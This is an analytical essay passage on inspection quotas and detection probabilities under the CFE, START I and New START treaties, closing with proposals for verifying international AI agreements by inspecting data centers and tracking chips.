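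Money and politics also kept the quotas down. In *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study written for the US Department of Energy during the talks, Houser (1990) assumed that both alliances would have to accept the least intrusive regime possible and that neither would tolerate a long-term foreign presence. The treaty has no portal monitoring and no general system of tags, which are marks that let inspectors recognise an individual weapon. Tagging every permitted tank would have turned a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged tanks, which is easier to check. Koulik and Kokoski suspect that the number of weapons to be tagged put the negotiators off.

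### The quota in four phases

The treaty took effect provisionally on 17 July 1992. Its *Protocol on Inspection* required each country to accept visits to 20% of its objects in the first 120 days, the baseline period. The quota was 10% a year for the next three years, while the parties destroyed their surplus weapons. It returned to 20% for another 120 days so that inspectors could check the reduced forces, then became 15% a year for the rest of the treaty.

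The quota was lowest during the reductions because inspectors could also check by watching weapons being destroyed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that these inspections had no quota and that the host could not refuse them.

The table applies the rules to an illustrative state with 400 objects.

| Phase | Visits the state must accept | Of these, challenge inspections at most | Most from any one country |
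|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 80 | 12 | 40 |
| Each of three reduction years | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Next 120 days | 80 | 12 | 40 |
| Each later year | 60 | 13 | 30 |

The last column reflects a rule that no country had to accept more than half of its quota in a calendar year from the same inspecting country. For simplicity, the table treats each phase as if it had a calendar year to itself.

The protocol also limited the number of teams in a country at once to two, or to 2% of the objects due for inspection in that period if that was more. For the state with 400 objects, 2% of 80 is 1.6, so the limit is two teams. Over 120 days, two teams have 240 team-days, or three for each of the 80 visits. If each team spent three days on one site and then left, the inspecting countries could use the whole quota only by keeping two teams in the country at all times.

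An inspection team could carry out several inspections on one trip. It could stay up to 48 hours for the first and 36 hours for each later one, with a limit of ten days in all. Six inspections of the maximum length would take nine and a half days.

Suppose, again for illustration, that four of the 400 objects have false declarations. If inspectors choose all the objects they visit at random, their chance of visiting at least one of the four is 59% in the first 120 days, 34% in a reduction year and 48% in a later year. These chances would hardly change if the state had 4,000 objects and still only four false declarations, because the number of visits would grow in proportion to the number of objects.

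Over the first three phases the state would receive 280 visits, equal to 70% of the number of its objects. If inspectors made a fresh random draw in each phase and each reduction year, about 47% of the objects would receive no visit (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). Inspectors could reduce that to 30% by never visiting the same object twice, but the host would then know that a regiment they had visited would not be inspected again.

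### Quotas by country

Koulik and Kokoski list the objects each country declared in February 1991. The next table applies the treaty's percentages to some of their figures and rounds the results to whole visits.

| Country | Objects | First 120 days | Each reduction year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 910 | 182 | 91 | 137 |
| Germany | 470 | 94 | 47 | 71 |
| France | 236 | 47 | 24 | 35 |
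| United Kingdom | 225 | 45 | 23 | 34 |
| Czechoslovakia | 185 | 37 | 19 | 28 |
| United States | 169 | 34 | 17 | 25 |
| Poland | 134 | 27 | 13 | 20 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All NATO | 1,899 | 380 | 190 | 285 |
| All former Warsaw Pact | 1,507 | 301 | 151 | 226 |

Luxembourg's quota would round down to zero, but the protocol required each country to accept at least one inspection of its objects a year. The figures for later years are approximate, because each new declaration changed the quota.

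The United States had no territory in the treaty area, so its 169 objects were all in other countries. Visits to them counted against the American quota. The share of visits in a host country that went to a foreign army could not exceed that army's share of the objects there, so inspectors could not spend all their visits to Germany on American bases.

Members of the same alliance could also inspect one another, up to five times a year for each pair of countries, and these visits counted against the host's quota. NATO's members agreed not to do this, but the former Warsaw Pact states made no such promise. Koulik and Kokoski calculated that the Eastern states' mutual visits could in principle reach 150 a year, almost the whole Eastern quota in a reduction year, but the smaller states would have run out of quota long before receiving the 25 visits each needed to reach that total. On the February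 1991 figures, the maximum in a reduction year would have been about 85 out of 151, so NATO could still have lost more than half of its visits. Koulik and Kokoski add that the treaty did not allow allies to inspect each other merely to use up the quota.

### Challenge inspections

A country could also ask to inspect an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across, without giving a reason. A team could spend up to 24 hours there.

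The protocol capped challenge inspections at 15% of the declared-site quota in the first three phases and 23% in later years, and each one used up a visit from that quota. If other countries made all 12 challenge inspections in the first phase of the 400-object example, 68 visits would remain for declared objects, and the chance of reaching at least one of the four false objects would fall from 59% to 53%. An inspecting country therefore had to weigh checking the declared list against searching for what was missing from it.

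The host could refuse a challenge inspection, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, it then had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no limited weapons. The right to refuse made challenge inspections weaker than declared-site visits, which a host could not refuse and could delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when other teams had already filled the limit.

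Land-based naval units and internal security forces did not count as objects of verification, even if they had tanks, so they could be inspected only through challenge inspections.

### A shorter list meant fewer visits

When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union declared one-third fewer objects than its representatives had mentioned during the talks. The Federation of American Scientists account of American planning describes this as a major surprise for NATO. Satellites had shown the Soviet army moving thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, in the two months before the signing, which was legal because the treaty did not yet exist. The Soviet Union had also transferred some units to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces, which it said the treaty did not cover. The dispute took seven months to negotiate and delayed ratification.

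If the illustrative state cut its list from 400 objects to 267, its baseline quota would drop from 80 visits to 53. The sampling fraction would still be 20%, so the inspections would look as thorough as before, but inspectors choosing sites at random from the list could not visit any of the 133 missing units. Under the INF Treaty's flat quota, a shorter list would have left more visits for each remaining site.

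A country could also shorten its list without hiding anything, by counting battalions within 15 kilometres of each other or of their regiment's headquarters as part of the regiment. One visit would then cover the whole regiment, but the country would receive fewer visits.

### How many visits were enough

Strait and Sicherman listed the chance of detecting a violation and the chance of a false accusation among the choices in setting any quota. A larger quota raises both chances.

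The 400-object example shows how much avoiding false accusations can conflict with catching cheating. Suppose inspectors miscount at 1% of the honest objects they visit. In 80 visits to a fully compliant state, they have a 55% chance of finding at least one apparent violation. If NATO protested only after finding at least two, the chance of a false accusation would fall to 19%. But the chance of visiting at least two of the four false objects in a cheating state is only 18%, compared with 59% for at least one. Changing the number of visits cannot both lower the chance of a false accusation and raise the chance of catching cheating, so inspectors would need a better way of checking each discrepancy.

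Koulik and Kokoski were more optimistic. On the February 1991 figures, NATO could make 301 baseline visits in the East, or 256 if it used its full allowance of challenge inspections. If 1% of Eastern objects held more equipment than declared, 256 random visits would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. That estimate uses a simplified formula, and the exact figure is 94%. They also argued that a violation on that scale would be hard to hide, because an alliance hiding a 10% excess of weapons in 1% of its units would have to keep about ten times the permitted number at each, which satellites or other sources would surely detect.

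The treaty limited the total holdings of countries and alliances, and regiments lent each other equipment and sent it away for repair. Extra tanks at one site were therefore not necessarily a violation, although the calculation treats them as one. The host only had to explain where they had come from, when they had arrived and how long they would stay. If tanks were missing, it had to say where they were. When the difference was more than 15% of the declared number, the team could go straight to the place the host had named, but this was a further inspection. For a regiment with 100 declared tanks, at least 16 would have to be missing to give the team that right.

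Koulik and Kokoski recommended using some visits for random checks and some to follow up on intelligence. They also thought a country might leave part of its quota unused to save money and show trust in the other side.

### How NATO shared its visits

The treaty left each alliance to divide its visits among its members. NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee gave each member the same share of visits to the East as it had of NATO's passive quota. By this rule, the United States would have received 8%, or about 20 of the 251 baseline visits available to NATO.

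The Americans wanted more visits, arguing that the number of their units in Europe understated their contribution to the alliance and that they had the experience, money and transport to carry out many inspections. European members wanted their own share, and FAS describes the debate as heated. The committee gave the United States 45 visits, or 18%. Some members with few objects did not want to set up their own inspection agencies, so they gave visits to the Americans on condition that their own inspectors could join the teams.

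American planners had expected to make 60 to 150 baseline visits, but the shorter Soviet list and the committee's decision reduced the estimate to 44 or 45. The US On-Site Inspection Agency planned its staff for that number and received 112 people, enough for seven full inspection teams and part of an eighth.

NATO had to fit all 251 visits into 120 days without having more than two teams in one country, or more than one at a site, at the same time. The committee's staff gave each member three-day slots, each with an assigned country, but let the member choose which object of verification to inspect. Russia was the most popular destination, so the schedule also gave every member some chance to inspect the places it cared about.

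The United States made 44 of its 45 visits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*. It cancelled a mission to Georgia because of civil unrest. Forty-three visits were to declared sites, and the other was a challenge inspection in Belarus. The teams went to nine countries, making 22 trips to one site each and 11 trips to two sites each.

The slots made it harder to combine visits. The treaty allowed a team 84 hours for two inspections, but a slot lasted only 72 hours. Russian teams had no such constraint and inspected ten American sites in two trips. The inspecting country paid for travel to and from the host country and the host paid for almost everything else, so Russia saved a good deal of money by making fewer trips. NATO spread its inspections more evenly, but each one cost more.

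### From notice to inspection

The inspecting country had to give at least 36 hours' notice of its team's arrival, compared with 16 hours under the INF Treaty. The notice included the entry point, the inspectors' names, the likely number of inspections and whether the first would be a challenge inspection. It also gave the time after landing when the team would name the first site. For a declared site, this had to be between one and 16 hours. The host could take up to six hours to prepare the site and had to bring the team there within nine hours of the team naming it, or 15 if the terrain was difficult.

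The team chose which object to inspect within half an hour of receiving a diagram of the site, and did not have to name it at the airport. The host then gave a briefing of up to an hour and had to explain any difference between the weapons present and those on the latest declaration. The team had up to nine inspectors and could stay for 48 hours.

The protocol's rules for declared-site visits, unlike the INF Treaty, do not ban moving items out after designation. A commander had up to nine hours to send tanks away, though he would have to account for their absence. The inspectors' second choice, which regiment to inspect at the site, gave some protection because a commander with several regiments there could not predict it.

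Inspectors could go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged only to another object of verification. They could not insist on entering a building through a door less than two metres wide, which is too narrow for a tank. Hosts could cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to sensitive places, which in practice often included prisons. If such a place held weapons limited by the treaty, the escorts had to say how many and convince the inspectors that there were no more.

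### The dispute over site boundaries

In August 1992, one month into the baseline period, Russia and some other former Soviet states changed their site diagrams. The original Soviet diagrams had shown several objects sharing one declared site, but the new ones gave each object its own site, bounded by internal roads and fences. The number of objects and the quota stayed the same, but each visit covered less ground because the shared areas of a base no longer belonged to any site.

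The change also meant that the team named the object when it named the site at the airport, instead of choosing it later, so the host's warning grew from about one hour to between six and nine. Ambassador Lynn Hansen complained to the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's forum for disputes, that a host could use the time to move equipment across a road into a different object. He described a dormitory with its left half in one declared site and its right half in another.

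American teams noted the problem in eight of their baseline inspection reports. In October 1992 a French team asked to inspect an object at Naro-Fominsk, near Moscow, while an American team was already at the base. General Sergey Tsygankov wanted to refuse because the treaty allowed only one team at a site. He let the French team in after realising that Russia's own diagrams showed the two objects as separate sites. Russia corrected its diagrams in December, and later inspections confirmed the change. Belarus and Ukraine did not correct theirs, according to FAS.

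### Suspension and withdrawal

The treaty survived these disputes. Watson (2020) reports more than 5,000 on-site inspections and 70,000 destroyed weapons systems, while *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) reports more than 5,500 inspections and 72,000 pieces of equipment. The inspection totals probably include visits to watch weapons being destroyed, and those visits had no quota.

The treaty's limits were harder to preserve than its inspections because they were set for two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. The parties signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) to replace the alliance limits with national ones. It never took effect. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia complained about the delay and about NATO's expansion.

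Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections. On paper, its passive quota was still 15% of its declared units a year, but without a current declaration there was no list for calculating the number of inspections or choosing the sites. The United States and other NATO members stopped accepting Russian inspections in November 2011. The treaty allowed a country to leave on 150 days' notice if it considered its supreme interests at risk, and Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. NATO members responded the same day, announcing that they would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

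Simonet, who worked on the treaty as a French adviser between 2008 and 2012, suggests that its definitions, weapon categories and verification rules could one day inspire a comprehensive ceasefire in Ukraine. The treaty's inspection quota would be difficult to reuse there. It is a share of declared units, so Russia and Ukraine would first have to tell each other where their brigades were. The CFE parties did this in peacetime, but armies that expect the fighting to resume would be much less willing.

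## START I and New START inspection limits, 1991–2026

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, went back to a flat quota. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, eight months after the CFE Treaty, to cut the missiles and bombers they could use to strike each other directly. It took effect in December 1994 and lasted 15 years. Each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year. Unlike the CFE quota, this number did not fall as the list of declared sites became much shorter.

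### Four types of visit

The official US *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes the four types of visit that made up the 28. In one type, inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors checked | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data update | Numbers and types of weapons at a declared site | 15, shared with suspect-site visits |
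| Suspect-site | That nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there | Part of the same 15 |
| Re-entry vehicle | Number of warheads on a deployed missile | 10 |
| Formerly declared facility | That a closed site had stayed closed | 3 |

Inspectors could use each of these three allowances at most twice a year at the same site. The 15 data visits therefore had to reach at least eight sites, and the ten warhead visits at least five bases. The rule protected individual bases from constant disruption and stopped an inspecting country from concentrating its whole sample on a few sites.

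Despite their name, suspect-site inspections could take place only at facilities on a list that both sides had agreed. They were not challenge inspections in the CFE sense, and each one counted against the quota for data visits.

Many other inspections did not count against the 28. Baseline inspections took place between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect. Each side could visit any new facility within 60 days of being notified of it, watch the other side destroy or convert weapons, and post monitors permanently at factories that assembled mobile missiles. There was also a small proportional quota. After an exercise in which mobile missiles left their bases, the other side could choose up to 40% of those bases at random and check that the missiles had returned.

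Fear of espionage shaped the rules on people too. Each side could have 400 approved inspectors and 300 approved factory monitors. The caps limited the work of background checks, which the FBI did for the United States. A host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but needed a serious one, such as a criminal conviction, to reject an inspector. According to the American analysis, inspectors were less of a counter-intelligence concern because they stayed for less time and moved about less freely.

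### How 28 visits became 18

New START took effect on 5 February 2011, replacing START I, which had expired in December 2009. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight were Type Two inspections, at other sites such as storage, repair and test facilities.

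New START's supporters said its 18 annual inspections were equivalent to START I's 28. Each of the ten Type One inspections combined a data update with a warhead count, which had required two inspections under START I. These ten therefore counted as 20, and the other eight brought the total to 28. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) accepts this and calls the two quotas "essentially equivalent". The quotas also match when each kind of check is counted separately.

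| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 28 | 18 |
| Checks of what a site held | 15 + 3 = 18 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Missiles opened to count warheads | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | About 70 | About 35 |
| Visits per site | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The site figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported New START. START I covered sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, while New START covered only Russian ones. The Center quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility under New START as under START I. That is true only if each Type One visit counts as two, because the number of visits per site rose by a little over a quarter.

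The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* makes the same two points, that each visit achieved more and that Russia had fewer sites left to check. But the second point is about Russia's forces, and having fewer sites would also have raised coverage under the old quota, to 0.8 visits per site (28 visits to 35 sites).

The equivalence also covers only the kinds of information that inspectors collected. Under START I, one team could count warheads at one base while another checked data at a different base. New START combined the two checks at the same base, so the maximum number of different sites inspectors could visit in a year fell from 28 to 18. START I's ten warhead inspections were also all for missiles, whereas under New START each Type One inspection of a bomber base left one fewer of the ten for missiles.

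Critics also objected that New START ended START I's portal monitoring, which had kept American monitors at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant. Instead, each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory and enter the missile's serial number in a shared database. Some critics feared that Russia could build up a reserve of undeployed mobile missiles, whose number the treaty did not limit, and quickly add them to its force in a crisis.

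The Congressional Research Service thought this less worrying than it had been in the 1980s. The Soviet Union was building dozens of missiles a year then, whereas Russia was adding fewer than ten, and after 15 years of START I the United States had a good idea of how many existed. One American inspector described the work at Votkinsk as monotonous, with months passing between missiles. Russia would also have needed launchers for any hidden missiles, and New START limited launchers to 800, including undeployed launchers and bombers. I find this answer convincing for the Russia of 2010, but it depends on a low rate of production. The case for permanent monitoring at the factory would be much stronger for a country that was building missiles quickly.

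### A Type One visit, step by step

The inspecting side first announced that a team was coming, without naming the base. The timetable then ran as follows.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice of the team's arrival | At least 32 hours before landing, on working days |
| Designation of the base and type of inspection | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Pre-inspection restrictions at the base | Within 1 hour of designation |
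| Arrival at the base | Within 24 hours of designation |

The notice period and travel time were longer than the INF Treaty's, which were 16 hours and nine hours. A base commander could have a full day between learning of a visit and meeting the inspectors, and for most of that time the pre-inspection restrictions were the main protection against tampering.

When the team reached a missile base, the host briefed it on the number of warheads on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it so that they could count the re-entry vehicles. The host could cover them to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. At an air base, the team could choose up to three bombers.

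The shared database gave only a total number of warheads for each base, so a host could in principle have adjusted the figure for one missile after the inspectors had picked it. The briefing prevented this because the host had to give a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. START I had used a cruder rule that assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a type, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more than that number.

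Inspectors could also read serial numbers, which the treaty called unique identifiers. START I had required them only for mobile missiles, but New START extended them to every missile and heavy bomber under its limits. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host applied each identifier with its own technology, decided its size and could never change the identifier. Inspectors read it from a spot the escort chose. On a Type One visit, they could read the identifier of only one deployed missile, which they picked, and of every undeployed missile on the site when the restrictions began.

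Only one team could be at a site at a time. A team could do a second inspection without flying home, but it had to say at the start whether it intended to, and it named the next site before finishing at the previous one. The annex also required site diagrams to show each inspection site's boundaries, which had to enclose at least the buildings meant for treaty-limited items. Where a base had several separate inspection sites, the roads between them were not part of any site, so inspectors could not examine a container on such a road until it arrived at a site.

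### What ten opened missiles can reveal

A year of Type One visits is a two-stage sample with a single missile per base. Suppose that a share p of all deployed missiles carry more warheads than the host has stated, and that inspectors choose missiles at random. By the simple formula in the FSIS table, the chance that ten visits find at least one overloaded missile is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

The table gives this chance for one year, and for longer periods in which the same missiles stay overloaded and every Type One visit goes to a missile base. The shares are illustrative.

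| Share of missiles overloaded | 1 year (10 visits) | 3 years (30 visits) | 9 years (90 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 60% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 84% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |

If two of the ten visits went to air bases, the one-year chance at a 5% share would fall from 40% to 34%.

Whether a 40% chance of detection each year is enough depends on what a country would gain by cheating. If a country with 500 deployed missiles (an illustrative number) put one extra warhead on 5% of them, it would have 25 more warheads, or 1.6% of the 1,550 limit. That is a small gain for the risk of being caught with more warheads on a missile than it declared in the inspection briefing. It would do better to load many extra warheads onto very few missiles.

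A clean record is weaker evidence about the total number of overloaded missiles. If 130 of the 500 missiles (26%) were overloaded, ten visits would still find nothing 5% of the time, so one clean year cannot rule out that many at the usual 95% confidence level. Ninety clean visits lower that limit to about 16 missiles (3.3%), so inspectors learn most of what they know about a force by going back year after year.

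Opening only one missile per base protects inspectors against a cheat who concentrates the violation in one place, although it seems wasteful after so much travel. In an illustrative force of ten bases with 40 missiles each, 20 of the 400 missiles are overloaded. The table compares two ways of choosing ten missiles to open.

| Where the 20 overloaded missiles are | One missile at each of ten bases | Ten missiles at one random base |
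|---|---|---|
| Two at every base | 40% | 44% |
| All at one base | 50% | 10% |

Inspecting ten missiles at one base is slightly better than inspecting one missile per base at detecting cheating that is spread evenly, because inspectors never open the same missile twice. It does very badly when the cheating is concentrated at one base, since nine times out of ten the inspectors go to a base with no extra warheads. If they inspect one missile per base, the cheater's best plan is to spread the extra warheads evenly, and the chance of detection never falls below 40%.

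### Ten visits against a fast violation

All these figures assume that the extra warheads are already in place. In *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, Edenburn and Trost (2000) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied what happens while a country is still loading them. They used the case of START II, a follow-on treaty that never took effect. It would have required Russia to eliminate 154 SS-18 missiles, which could carry ten warheads each. Russia was to remove the warheads by the end of 2003 and destroy the missiles by the end of 2007, so for four years it could have put the warheads back.

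Edenburn and Trost assumed that re-arming a missile took 12 hours and that Russia could re-arm eight a day. With ten warhead inspections a year, they put the chance of discovery before all 154 missiles were ready at a little under 25%. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Re-arming them all would take about 19 days, and ten inspections a year come about 36 days apart, so on average about half an inspection would fall within that time. On average, about half the missiles would be re-armed at the time of an inspection, so it would have about a 50% chance of finding one. Multiplying the two gives about 25%, and allowing for the chance of two discoveries lowers this slightly.

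The United States would have needed roughly 2,000 inspections a year, or more than five a day, to have a 90% chance of catching Russia before it had re-armed 30 missiles. Edenburn and Trost estimated that these would cost about $20 million a year. No host would have accepted that many inspections. Satellites were an alternative, but they cannot see into a closed silo, so they would have had to photograph the loading in progress. That would have taken about 9,000 random images a year, at a cost of roughly $46 million.

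With ten inspections, the first visit after Russia had re-armed every missile would still be certain to discover it. For earlier warning, Edenburn and Trost preferred random aircraft flights or sensors on the silo doors, which inspectors could check at random or read remotely. If a sensor records every opening, inspectors can discover a violation on a later visit even if the warheads are gone, which they could not do by counting warheads.

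The assumption of eight missiles a day is close to a worst case. A government re-arming its whole force in 19 days would probably be preparing for a war, and might refuse the next inspection. Small annual quotas work better against slow cheating in peacetime, when a violation has to stay hidden for years to be useful.

### How many visits each side made

Inspections under New START began in April 2011. According to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, each side used all 18 of its visits that year. The US government's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) tallies inspections as of 18 October 2012, about three and a half months before the second treaty year ended.

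| | Type One (of 10) | Type Two (of 8) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Russia | 7 | 5 | 12 |

An even pace would have put each side at between 12 and 13 visits, so neither was saving many for later. Russia knew that the United States had only one Type One visit left. In Dresher's game, an inspector in that position has lost most of its power to deter. But real inspectors also wanted information, and a side had little to gain from saving visits if they lapsed at the end of the year.

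The two countries had carried out 252 inspections by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association. That is exactly seven years at 36 a year, so both must have used their full quotas every year, including the one in the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* gives a total of 328 in the spring of 2020, four of them from that year. The other 324 equal nine years at 36, which again matches full use.

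The total stayed at 328. Over the 15 years to February 2026, the quotas would have allowed 540 visits, so 212 never took place.

### The pause and the exemption clause

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to SIPRI, each had made only two of the 18 inspections it was allowed that year. The treaty stayed in force, and in February 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years, the longest extension it allowed. The two sides kept exchanging data and notifications, and from 2021 they discussed how to restart inspections.

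Those talks had not succeeded by 8 August 2022, when Russia closed its facilities to inspection under a treaty clause that let a party exempt them. The Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of trying to resume inspections on terms that gave the American side one-sided advantages. It also said that Washington had attempted an inspection without prior notice while some issues remained unresolved. The State Department declined to discuss the details because talks about the treaty are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge Russia's claims.

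Part of the dispute was over whether Russian inspectors could still travel to the United States after the sanctions that followed the invasion of Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the Biden administration maintained that they could, since they had visas, their aircraft had usable routes, and they could also take commercial flights. Russia had also complained since at least 2018 about how the United States had converted some submarine missile launchers and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The United States replied that it had put them on display and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed.

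In early 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty. It argued that Moscow had misused the exemption clause and had failed to reschedule a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. The United States could not use its quota of 18 visits once Russia could exempt every site, and the commission that might have settled the dispute was not meeting.

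On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that he made Russia's return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine and bringing France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia promised to respect the treaty's main limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but it stopped carrying out the verification provisions. The United States responded by withholding some of its own information and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

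### Judging the limits without inspectors

Both sides still had satellites, which can count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads inside a closed missile. American assessments in the following years reflected this limitation. In its January 2025 report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

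Ten Type One visits alone would probably not have settled that question. If Russia had hidden extra warheads on 2% of its missiles, the visits would have had only an 18% chance of finding one of those missiles. The United States had also lost Russia's regular declarations of its warhead totals and the briefings that gave the number on every missile at a base. Those figures would have shown even a small excess unless Russia lied about particular missiles. Most of the numbers came from the declarations, and inspections made it risky to falsify them.

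### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no second extension. Putin had proposed that both governments keep to its limits for a year, but President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Trump called instead for a new, modernised treaty, and his officials wanted China to take part.

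Accounts from that month differ on how much remained. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that they had agreed to work on a successor. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) describes a situation with no binding limits on the two arsenals and no active negotiations for new ones. None of the three describes an inspection arrangement.

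The next formal step came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The full text of their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has one paragraph on nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement contains no limits, no date for the talks and no provision for verification.

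The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures, including advance notice of certain missile launches. It suggests a similar launch agreement among the United States, Russia and China as a feasible next step. A more ambitious idea is for all three to voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China could probably accept because it is unlikely to reach that number. Each country would have to check the others' compliance with its own satellites. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has the right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces.

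## Proposals for inspecting AI data centers, 2023–2026

In 2023, researchers began working out how governments might verify an AI agreement. By then, American and Russian inspectors had not visited each other's missile bases for three years. Baker reviewed the nuclear treaties that year to explain how declarations, satellites and visits had supported one another, and where they had failed. In 2024, Wasil and co-authors listed inspections among ten methods for verifying AI agreements.

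Later proposals differ considerably on the purpose of on-site visits, given that cameras, electricity data and even the chips themselves could provide information year-round. A yearly cap on visits would hamper some of these proposals far more than others.

### Counting chips and leaving cameras behind

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, assume a bilateral AI agreement between the United States and China in which each country suspects the other of cheating with all the resources of a state.

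The simplest proposed method needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit a data center, count its chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that the declared chips stay there. The high-tech alternative is to check a chip's location remotely. Servers around the world would send the chip messages and time its replies. A signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a five-millisecond round trip is at most about 500 kilometers away. The weakness of this method is that anyone who extracted the secret key identifying the chip could have another device answer from the declared address.

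Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to find, while the chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. Developers may also learn to train one model across many sites, and then searching for single large buildings would not be enough to detect the training.

The plan's summary gives no annual number of visits, and the plan hardly needs one, because the first count resembles a baseline inspection and the cameras resemble the American monitoring post at the Votkinsk missile plant. But the plan would need many inspectors at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a ten-person team reads one serial number every 30 seconds for eight hours a day. The team would check 9,600 chips a day and would need more than ten days for a site with 100,000. Ten such teams would need about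 210 days to check the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. For a full first count, a treaty would have to allow much longer visits than the INF Treaty did.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a site keep a register of its chips' work, so that inspectors can check that it is not training a forbidden model. Inspectors could test the register by re-running part of a declared job in a data center that both governments trust. The operator would then argue that the remaining unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation.

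That argument is harder to make than it sounds. If the operator of a site with 10,000 chips could account for 95% of their time (both numbers are illustrative), the other 5% would come to 4.4 million chip-hours a year, or about 18 days of work by the whole site. Across twenty such sites, the unexplained time would equal a full year of one site's work, and distributed training might let the operators pool it.

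Another proposal would be easier to inspect. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow links could carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code. Occasional visits suit this method well, since a team could check on any day whether the links were still slow.

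Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and they concede that consent to the access they ask for may be hard to get. More access can often make up for missing technology, as they emphasise, but the plan available soonest is therefore also the most intrusive. New START let a host cover its warheads before inspectors counted them. A data center operator may find it harder to cover what is sensitive, because the arrangement of the racks and the network can itself be a secret.

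### Hardware that watches the chips

In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looked for a way to check computations without exposing them in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms might soon get far more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

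They concluded that governments could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Under their scheme, governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a separate data center that each side had checked and that could process sensitive records without revealing them. Their survey includes human inspectors as one of many components, along with cryptography, tamper-resistant enclosures and monitoring of the electricity supply.

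Relying on hardware makes sense because an inspector standing beside a rack cannot tell whether it is training a model or answering customers, and a visit lasts a day or two while the chips run all year. Hardware that monitors continuously also makes the number of visits less important, as the factory monitors did under the INF Treaty.

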